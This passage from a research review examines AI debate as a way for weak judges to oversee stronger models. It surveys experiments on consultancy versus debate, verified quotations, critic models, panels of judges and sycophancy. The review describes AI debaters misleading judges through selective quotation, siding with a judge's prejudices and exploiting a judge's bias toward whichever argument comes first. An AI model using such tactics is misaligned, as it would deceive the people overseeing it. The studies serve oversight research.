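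The presence of an opponent probably explains why consultants improved more at arguing for false answers, while debaters improved more at arguing for true ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants had more room to improve at lying because their developers had already trained them to argue for true answers, but the debaters had the same training. If a model writes 16 arguments for a true answer, a few are likely to contain a passage that settles the question, and picking the most convincing argument will tend to find one. If the answer is false, the most convincing argument will tend to be one that makes weak evidence look good, and an opponent who has read the story can quote what it leaves out. The tournament results fit this explanation, since stronger debaters used longer quotations and more of their quotations were genuine.

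The finding is limited because best-of-N can choose only among things a model is already inclined to write, and these models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues said they did not know whether debate would work with deceptive models. Most of the evidence on skill also comes from model judges. Human judges were less accurate after debates between two weaker models, which is consistent with that evidence, but they were answering a different set of questions.

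### Finding the passage or refuting the lie

Supporters of debate expect an opponent to help the judge by exposing falsehoods. A simpler possible explanation for the results so far is that debaters help by finding the few relevant lines in a long story. If so, debate would offer much less to a judge who can already see the evidence. Elasky and colleagues suspect that finding these lines explains some of the benefit, because the benefit shrinks when the judge can read the passage.

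Several results support them. In the first Parrish study, extracts helped the judges but arguments did not. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, model judges who had a debate did better than those who had neither debate nor article, but no better than those who had the article itself. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the debaters' own words helped the dishonest side on balance. Their model judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue.

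The most detailed test comes from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Besides training debaters, they tried to find out which part of a debate helps the judge, and compared four arrangements:

- With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two results, accuracy was 72%.
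- When the judge read both consultants side by side, although neither had seen the other's case, accuracy was 75%.
- In a full debate, where each side could reply to the other, accuracy was 77%.

So seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate appeared before either debater replied to the other. The other two points may not come from refutation either, because the researchers trained the debaters and the consultants separately. Debates that ended after the opening statements also produced verdicts as accurate as debates that included a reply. Either these fairly small models were bad at refuting each other, or the judge gained little from reading their refutations.

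Debate can help a judge without showing them more of the text. In the 2023 study, judges saw less of the story in debates (3.5%) than in consultancies (5.8%), yet did better after debates. They needed the particular passage that one side wanted to leave out. Similarly, in Milgrom and Roberts's model of a naive judge, each party supplies the facts that the other omits. An opponent can protect the judge in this way without refuting anything.

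An opponent might also deter some lies, which would then never appear in the transcript. Michael and colleagues thought the open-ended length of their debates had this effect, because a debater could never be sure of having the last word. They gave this as one reason for succeeding where Parrish and colleagues had failed, along with the judge being able to ask questions and unable to skim the story. The later experiments give little support to the explanations based on length and questions. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and that extra rounds did not help model judges. The most likely reason is therefore that the judge could not skim the story, although the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

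Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that an opponent helped human judges even when no text was hidden from them.

### What a liar can do with real quotations

Nearly all these results depend on quotations that the judge can trust. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. They point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell which story was real.

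Verified quotation turns part of the debate from what the economic models call cheap talk into disclosure. Debaters can no longer forge the text, but they can still choose what to quote, where to cut the quotation off and what to say it means.

One question in the second Parrish study asked about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a real line in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, then argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. The best available reply was to quote another line, in which the masters only want to question and examine their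 captives. Verifying quotations protects the judge here only because an opponent knows that the second line exists.

In about a quarter of the debates that misled human judges in the 2024 study, the right answer was hard to prove with quotations. In 14%, it depended on large inferences from the text. This seriously handicaps the honest side, because most of the judges who gave feedback said they relied mainly on quotations. Some model judges believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

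Outside reading tests, a debater would need other evidence to cite, such as trusted publications, the output of a computer program or the result of an experiment. Michael and colleagues doubted that every kind of expertise could provide such evidence. A specialist's intuition may rest on thousands of past cases, none of which would convince a judge on its own.

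## When does an opponent fail to help the judge?

A supervisor can usually see the work, such as a program an AI system has written, but the hard part is telling whether it is right. Several experiments imitate this by using a judge who sees everything the experts see but is less able than they are.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues turned nine existing tests into two-option questions. Three hid an article from the judge. The other six hid nothing and covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and college questions with pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

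Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when roles were assigned, though Kenton's team called consultancy a weak baseline. Debate had mixed results compared with a judge who answered alone. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than without it. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better (*p* = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself. The team gave little weight to the Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro results, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. The results from the other two judges show a small gain at best.

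With open roles, judges believed right and wrong consultants about equally. Adding an opponent made judges agree less often with either. They caught many more wrong answers but also rejected some right ones, so their overall accuracy was no higher. This may still be better for training, where accepting wrong answers does the most harm.

The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical mistake, often after the losing debater had pointed out the exact flaw in the other side's case. A better debater cannot easily fix this, because the judge already had what it needed and did not use it. In the hidden-text experiments, by contrast, honest debaters often lost because they failed to produce the key evidence. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous,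 and the dishonest debater had chosen the reading that suited its answer.

### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported results from newer models on harder tasks. In their version of debate, one model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then argue their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model labels the solution correct or incorrect. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

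The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge could see each problem and solution in full. Software checked the solutions, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

They scored judges by *macro-F1* instead of plain accuracy. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 75% accurate but catches no errors. Macro-F1 averages one score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. The score for incorrect solutions combines the fraction of the judge's rejections that were right with the fraction of wrong solutions the judge rejected. A judge who accepts everything gets zero for incorrect solutions and about 43 out of 100 overall.

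| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two results are not, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

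The first figure in the table is probably too high. The researchers had instructed the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests. In one debate, both experts correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them over a supposed bug that a line of the program already prevented. When the researchers removed these instructions, the judge did about eight points better in consultancy and hardly any better in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more reliable estimate.

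Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, these false acceptances fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts, from 18.3% to 8.3%, and from 27.7% to 18.5%. Wrongful rejections stayed below 4% throughout.

With the Opus pair, the proposer's one-sided explanation helped the judge recognise good solutions but also made bad ones more convincing. When the judge saw only the proposed solution to a puzzle, 21.0% of its verdicts were wrongful rejections and 16.0% were false acceptances. When it also read the proposer's defence, wrongful rejections fell to 2.5% and false acceptances rose to 27.7%. With a critic, wrongful rejections stayed rare, at 0.8%, and false acceptances fell most of the way back to their original level.

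### What the critic must know and the judge must do

Elasky's team found two differences between the pairs that gained and the pairs that did not. One was whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could unaided. In all five pairs the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that alone did not produce a gain. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying solutions, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge could gain much from its critic.

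A further test supports this explanation. The researchers gave the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair to a judge of the same size as the critic. This judge scored almost the same as the smaller one in debate (83.7 against 83.3) but much higher in consultancy (80.5 against 69.2), so the gain from adding a critic shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

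The other difference was whether the judge checked what the critic said or merely repeated it. One programming problem gives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and asks for a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, where a point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried its own case, with *n* and *s* both equal to 3. The smallest total for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have rejected this input, and the judge changed its verdict.

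The gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. A program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1, and the critic objected to that case. The judge drew up a table that wrongly showed the program handling zero separately, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus label sampled transcripts by whether the judge did any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67% and 53%. The three judges that benefited from a critic checked in at least 88% of cases in both conditions. Nobody compared Opus's labels with a human's, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fall in the gpt-oss judge's checking is too large to dismiss.

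Telling a judge to check does not reliably help. The instructions for the programming task already required independent verification. When Kenton and colleagues asked judges in the 2024 experiments to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy either stayed the same or fell. They suspected weak judges were replacing the experts' reasoning with worse reasoning of their own.

The experiment used only five pairs of models, and the researchers arrived at the two conditions by looking at those same pairs. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether failing just one would prevent a gain. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the same work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also say that debate helped once the judge was above a threshold of capability, but five pairs are too few to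 locate such a threshold. On the programming problems, the judge that benefited could solve 65% by itself, and the two that did not could solve 59% and 52%.

### Rebuttals, and reasons that do not settle the answer

The rebuttals added little. When Elasky and colleagues showed judges only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the three successful pairs reached the same verdict as in a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues had found much the same with hidden stories. These results fit poorly with the 2018 proposal, which relied on a chain of objections and replies. Elasky and colleagues note that their models were not trained to debate, and that later speeches might become useful once models learn to use them.

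Their critic was also less adversarial than the word "debate" suggests. It could agree with the proposer, and the instructions for the programming task described the exchange as a collaborative review in which both sides could win. In the successful pairs, the judges' final scores were within three points of the critic's own. The judges had gained a good second opinion, but the experiment does not show how they would have done with a critic rewarded for winning.

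Even an honest critic can mislead a judge when a correct answer is supported by bad reasoning. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. If a critic correctly points out a bad step, a judge who has to rule on the final answer may reject it even though it is right. The researchers dropped these problems from the main experiments for that reason.

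A related problem is that faulty marking can make a judge's correct verdict look like an error. In an earlier experiment with a different set of programming tasks, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the solutions that the tests had marked wrong, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to flaws in the tasks. Of the 1,140 they reviewed, 646 had a flaw such as an ambiguous instruction or a test that no correct program could pass. Some of the apparent false acceptances were therefore correct.

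### People and AI models as judges of fact

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study that used both people and AI models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. There was no document against which anyone could verify a quotation.

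The 507 human participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with correct and mistaken beliefs roughly equal. Each participant then chose between two specific statements on the topic, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 who questioned a lone consultant instead, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, the largest rise of any single-judge condition.

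This is good evidence that debate changed minds in the right direction, but the resulting judgements were still poor. Participants who began with the mistaken general belief went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, still worse than a coin toss. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. With groups this small, chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. However, people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Among people who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more.

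The rules may have favoured the truth, because they required each debater to stay consistent with a general claim, and a debater free to tell a smaller lie would have been harder to catch. The researchers set this requirement to keep the two sides distinct. It meant that a debater defending the false account of American policy on supersonic flight had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, while its opponent could mention Concorde.

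The AI judges started from a very different position. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate for models that the researchers had not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
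| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate was no better for this judge than hearing one side.

Much of the small models' loss came from a bias towards whichever argument came first. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, and Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first but 27.3% when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Such a judge is hardly weighing the arguments, and a dishonest debater could win by speaking first.

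The researchers gave AI judges mistaken beliefs by writing the false general claim into the model's instructions. Most of the more than 75,000 model judgements came from judges with an induced belief, true or false. Debate helped some models and not others. Among judges given the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

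### Panels of judges

A panel might correct its members' errors if they do not all make the same ones. To test this with people, Carro and colleagues took participants who had read the same debate, sorted them afterwards into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The two post-debate scores were the highest of any human condition, but voting added little, since about 61% of individuals in a largely overlapping pool were right after a debate.

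Discussing the debate did not reliably improve people's accuracy. In groups that discussed it in a chat room, accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% afterward, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

The AI panels had three or seven members. In most of them, every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers gave a bare majority either the true or the false general belief. Members who were in the minority after the debate were more likely than those in the majority to change their answer during the discussion. In three-member panels, 25.1% of the minority did so, compared with 8.2% of the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

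Outnumbered judges changed their minds more often when their belief was true than when it was false. In three-member panels, outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. With seven members, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their evidence for that is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that majorities sway judges. The difference in the three-member panels was not statistically significant, and the models may have followed an instruction to believe something false more stubbornly than an instruction to believe something true.

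Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers counted panels that failed to agree, about 4% of the total, as wrong, which could explain much of the fall.

Mixed panels, whose seven members came from several models and had different demographic personas, did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and outnumbered judges now moved towards the right answer more often (27.8%) than away from it (11.1%). The experiment cannot show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Going from three members to seven did not reliably help any kind of panel. Seven copies of one model with the same false belief repeat the same mistake, as theorists of debate juries had predicted.

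### Why people gained and AI judges mostly did not

The most likely explanation, which Carro and colleagues favour, is that most of the people did not know the facts and could learn them from the debaters, who did. For these people, the experiment was close to the ones with a hidden story, except that the hidden information was in the debaters' training instead of a document. The larger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so the debaters could teach them little and could talk them out of what they knew.

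That explanation doesn't cover the small models, which had plenty of room to improve but got worse. They could not make use of the arguments, the same problem Kenton and colleagues suspected in Gemma 7B. Kenton's team also suggested that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but seldom to judge arguments, which would put AI judges at a disadvantage compared with people. If so, training models to judge debates should narrow the gap.

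The AI judges with induced false beliefs are a poor match for mistaken people. They were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept to the false answer may have been following the instruction to hold that view, with the true answer still in its memory. A person who thinks that nobody has built a supersonic airliner really believes it, and a mention of Concorde may be enough to correct them.

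The tasks also differed in whether judges could test an objection themselves. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could do so by working through a program or comparing two grids, and the better ones did. Judges of a short debate about mirror-image molecules can't. They must decide which side sounds more plausible, unless they already know the fact and so hardly need the debate.

These differences probably matter more than whether the judge is a person or a machine. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the stories were hidden from the judges, so neither people nor machines could know the answer beforehand, and debate helped both.

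## Do experts flatter the judge, and does flattery lower accuracy?

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's beliefs but did not share them with the debaters, so the debaters did not know which prejudices to play to. By contrast, *PersistBench* (2026) tests models that store information about their users, including their beliefs. On average, the models endorsed the user's stored beliefs in 89% of tests about health and 99% of tests about money. Turning off the memory made this much less common.

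Sycophancy can take three forms in a debate. A debater can tell the judge what the judge wants to hear, a debater can give in to the other debater, or the judge can go along with whoever sounds most confident. In the last case, even a good objection may make no difference.

### Where the habit comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial chatbots, and that both people and the models trained to predict their ratings often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) still describes sycophancy as largely a product of training on such ratings, although *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence is observational.

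Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested the explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, and then trained on people's preferences between answers. Two of them had a final round of training on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the three models' average score at each stage.

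| Test of sycophancy | Text prediction | Example conversations | Preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training changed very little on the first and third tests. On the second, the later stages made the models more agreeable, so the old explanation is partly right but incomplete. Users' approval could also influence training earlier, if developers pick example conversations that users would like. All three models are far smaller than the leading chatbots, which may behave differently.

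Changing an answer is not always flattery, either. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which that question alone made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. They changed their answers 37% of the time. Tests like the first one in the table probably count some of this instability as sycophancy.

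### Choosing the judge's side

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gave debaters an opportunity to flatter the judge. They first asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its position, which left 145.

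For each question, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. When a model put duty above revenge, for instance, the judge was a vindictive person who sympathised with vigilantes. The researchers told the model that its goal was to convince this judge, and asked which side it would like to defend.

The models often abandoned their own position for the judge's when the researchers described the judge to them, but rarely did so without that description (*p* < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). Claude and Gemini switched less often when they expected an opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often.

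Since the models had instructions to win, taking the judge's side was a sensible tactic. An interested expert would do the same, so the experiment doesn't show that models flatter out of habit. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates, did not play the vindictive character and had instructions to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters will choose a side to suit the judge, but not that this helps them win. Because the debate questions had no right answers, it also can't show whether verdicts became less accurate.

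The researchers then found that all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed than when they argued against it. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments that the same model had written for each side, it tended to rate the ones against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human liars, who tend to tell longer and more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether it applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that many of the models' beliefs were easy to defend. One question was whether a student should search the internet for answers during an online exam. A plain argument for "no" will usually win, while an argument for "yes" has to be ingenious and will probably still lose.

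The judge's behaviour fits this explanation. In debates where both sides argued at the same time, Haiku picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues likewise found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that AI judges score a bare assertion that matches their training higher than a well-made argument against it. Carro's team took the advantage of arguing for one's own beliefs as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but this evidence is weak if the judge already shared the debaters' opinions.

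### Giving in to the other debater

Debaters in the 2025 experiment could not change sides once they had started. In much other AI research, "debate" means that several models answer a question, read each other's answers and may then revise their own. No model has to defend a fixed answer, so the models can agree too soon.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in these discussions as agreeing too much, for the sake of harmony and at the expense of the task. A sycophantic debater drops a right answer to match someone else's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge adopts an answer because it is polished or confidently stated. The researchers tested two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on general knowledge and common-sense questions, with and without a judge to choose between the debaters' answers.

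The paper's main measure, the *disagreement collapse rate*, covers questions on which the debaters disagreed at first and at least one was right. It is the share of these questions that did not end with all the debaters agreeing on the right answer or, if there was a judge, with the judge choosing it. When two copies of Qwen discussed common-sense questions, the rate was 82% without a judge and 41% with one. The 82% figure overstates how often debaters gave in, because it includes discussions in which they still disagreed at the end. Overall accuracy was 85.5% for a single Qwen, 83.6% for two without a judge and 86.7% for two with a judge.

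Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored how much each debater merely echoed the others. These scores correlated strongly (0.90) with how often debaters abandoned right answers. For judges, the correlation between echoing and choosing wrong answers was weaker (0.64). The correlation for debaters is little evidence that echoing made them abandon right answers. GPT-5-mini's instructions listed changing an answer to match others as a sign of sycophancy, so both measures partly count the same event.

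Yao's team also varied sycophancy directly by writing eight sets of instructions. These ranged from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if that makes it less accurate. When two copies of Qwen debated common-sense questions, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% and was lowest when both were peacemakers. When Qwen debated Llama, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest when both were troublemakers. The largest gap in any setting was 5.9 percentage points, on general knowledge.

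These figures compare the best and worst of dozens of combinations, so luck probably explains part of each gap. Still, the worst combinations usually had very agreeable debaters, while the best often paired an agreeable debater with a combative one. Yao and colleagues conclude that some agreeableness is useful, which makes sense because a debater who never gives way can't accept a correction.

Making the judge more or less agreeable had hardly any effect. Its accuracy on common-sense questions stayed around 86% to 87%. This may be because a judge who must choose between two debaters can't please both, so an instruction to be agreeable doesn't favour either answer.

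An honest debater's concession hurts accuracy more than a dishonest debater's concession helps it, because the judge relies on the honest debater's objections. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when both debaters argue to the end. If the honest debater concedes, the judge hears two experts agree on a falsehood and will probably accept it, losing an 80% chance of being right. If the dishonest debater concedes, the judge goes from an 80% chance to near certainty, a gain of only about 20 points. Dishonest debaters would therefore have to concede four times as often as honest ones for accuracy to stay the same. If the judge were right 90% of the time, they would have to concede nine times as often.

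Models do not seem to concede so selectively. Hao and colleagues studied copies of GPT-4o that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. When shown only the other copies' answers, 29% adopted one of them. Of these changes, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. This was a discussion among five models without a judge, so it is only a rough guide to a two-sided debate, but the ratio is well below four to one.

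The copies' accuracy depended strongly on how many of the other four gave the right answer. When the researchers controlled those four answers, accuracy was 6% if none was right, 14% if one was, 61% if two were and 89% if three were. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites research in which a single correct dissenter made models much less likely to yield, but in Hao's experiment one dissenter helped only a little.

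Rules can prevent early concessions by assigning each debater a side and forbidding it to give up, as Carro's team did in 2025. The judge then always hears an objection. But when a question has a right answer, one debater must argue for a wrong one.

### What the judge already believes

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking airborne germs. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, either as two opposing debaters or as a single consultant with a randomly assigned side. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after the sessions.

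| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points |

The last column shows debate's lead over consultancy, not the improvement that debate produced. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate but made the sceptics more accurate. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the groups (*p* = 0.13), so the study does not establish that debate helps one group more than the other.

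It is also a weak test of whether debate can overcome a false belief. Sceptics began only two to four points behind mainstream judges, so their general views had little effect on how well they judged these particular claims.

Consultants were assigned sides at random, so some happened to argue for what the judge already thought, as a sycophant would. Judges' accuracy in those sessions barely changed, going from 60.0% to 61.3%, so agreement did harm mainly by leaving judges' mistakes uncorrected. When the judge and consultant were both wrong, only 19% of judges ended up right. Among judges who started out wrong and then heard a debate, between 33% and 62% ended up right, and the most confident were the hardest to persuade.

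Consultants who contradicted the judge were no better overall. They corrected 75% of mistaken judges when they argued for the truth, but talked 51% of correct judges out of the right answer when they argued for a falsehood. Accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o played judges with the same backgrounds and beliefs as the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3% when they did not. Knowing the judge's beliefs evidently did not make the debaters more misleading. Both debaters had this knowledge and neither could switch to the answer the judge preferred, so their attempts to exploit what they knew may have cancelled out. GPT-4o was also not trained to win these debates. In the sessions with human judges, Rahman and colleagues found that it relied mostly on conflicting evidence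 and rarely tried to build rapport.

### Trusting a confident machine

A judge can defer to an expert who isn't trying to please. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and then researched the topic online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

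After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped somewhat. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. But this is weak evidence, because a non-expert often can't find a mistake about contract law in 20 minutes.

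Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. For the problems GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

GPT-4 did not know what the participants thought, so it was not flattering them. The participants were deferring to a source they expected to be right. The main experiment had no opponent who could have shown them the contradiction they missed. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time.

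### Does flattery cause false verdicts?

Recchia's team did not vary sycophancy, and Rahman's team varied only which side the consultant took. To show that flattery itself causes mistakes, researchers have to vary how agreeable the expert is and check the judge's answers against the truth. Two experiments did this with a single adviser.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After people guessed, a chatbot gave them more examples. If someone guessed that the numbers go up by two, a chatbot told to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, while one told to challenge it might offer 2-8-14. Both sequences obey the true rule, so a chatbot can mislead people through its choice of examples without saying anything false.

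Participants found the rule 29.5% of the time when the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 14.1% when it challenged their guess, 8.4% when it confirmed their guess, and 5.9% when it was an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The random examples, which were unrelated to the participant's guess, gave the clearest benefit. Their advantage over the ordinary chatbot was highly significant, but the difference between challenging and confirming was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

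In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025) had novices solve problems with chatbots that either endorsed their misconceptions or corrected them. Only the correcting chatbot significantly improved their performance, and 71% of participants did not notice the sycophancy. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that a lone adviser who flatters can cause mistakes that a more independent one would prevent.

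There is less evidence about debate. Yao's team varied how agreeable debaters were on questions with known answers, and very agreeable debaters tended to lower accuracy by a few points, but they were flattering each other rather than the judge. None of these experiments let debaters who knew the judge's false belief choose which side to defend on questions with known answers. Carro's 2025 results suggest that both debaters might choose the judge's side, leaving nobody to argue for the truth. The open debates of Kenton and colleagues prevent this by requiring the second debater to oppose whichever side the first one chooses.

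## Can style alone move a judge to the false answer?

Flattery works only if the debater knows or can guess what the judge thinks, but a debater could try technical vocabulary, long speeches and confident but faulty reasoning on any judge.

We can't tell from ordinary debates whether these devices work, because persuasive debaters often have better evidence too. The stronger debaters in Khan and colleagues' tournament also used longer quotations. If a long speech wins, the judge may have been impressed by its length or may have learned one more relevant fact from it. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to rewrite one side's speeches, keep the facts the same and compare the verdicts. The true side must be rewritten as often as the false one, or a preference for rewritten speeches would look like a preference for falsehood.

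### Detective stories with one side rewritten

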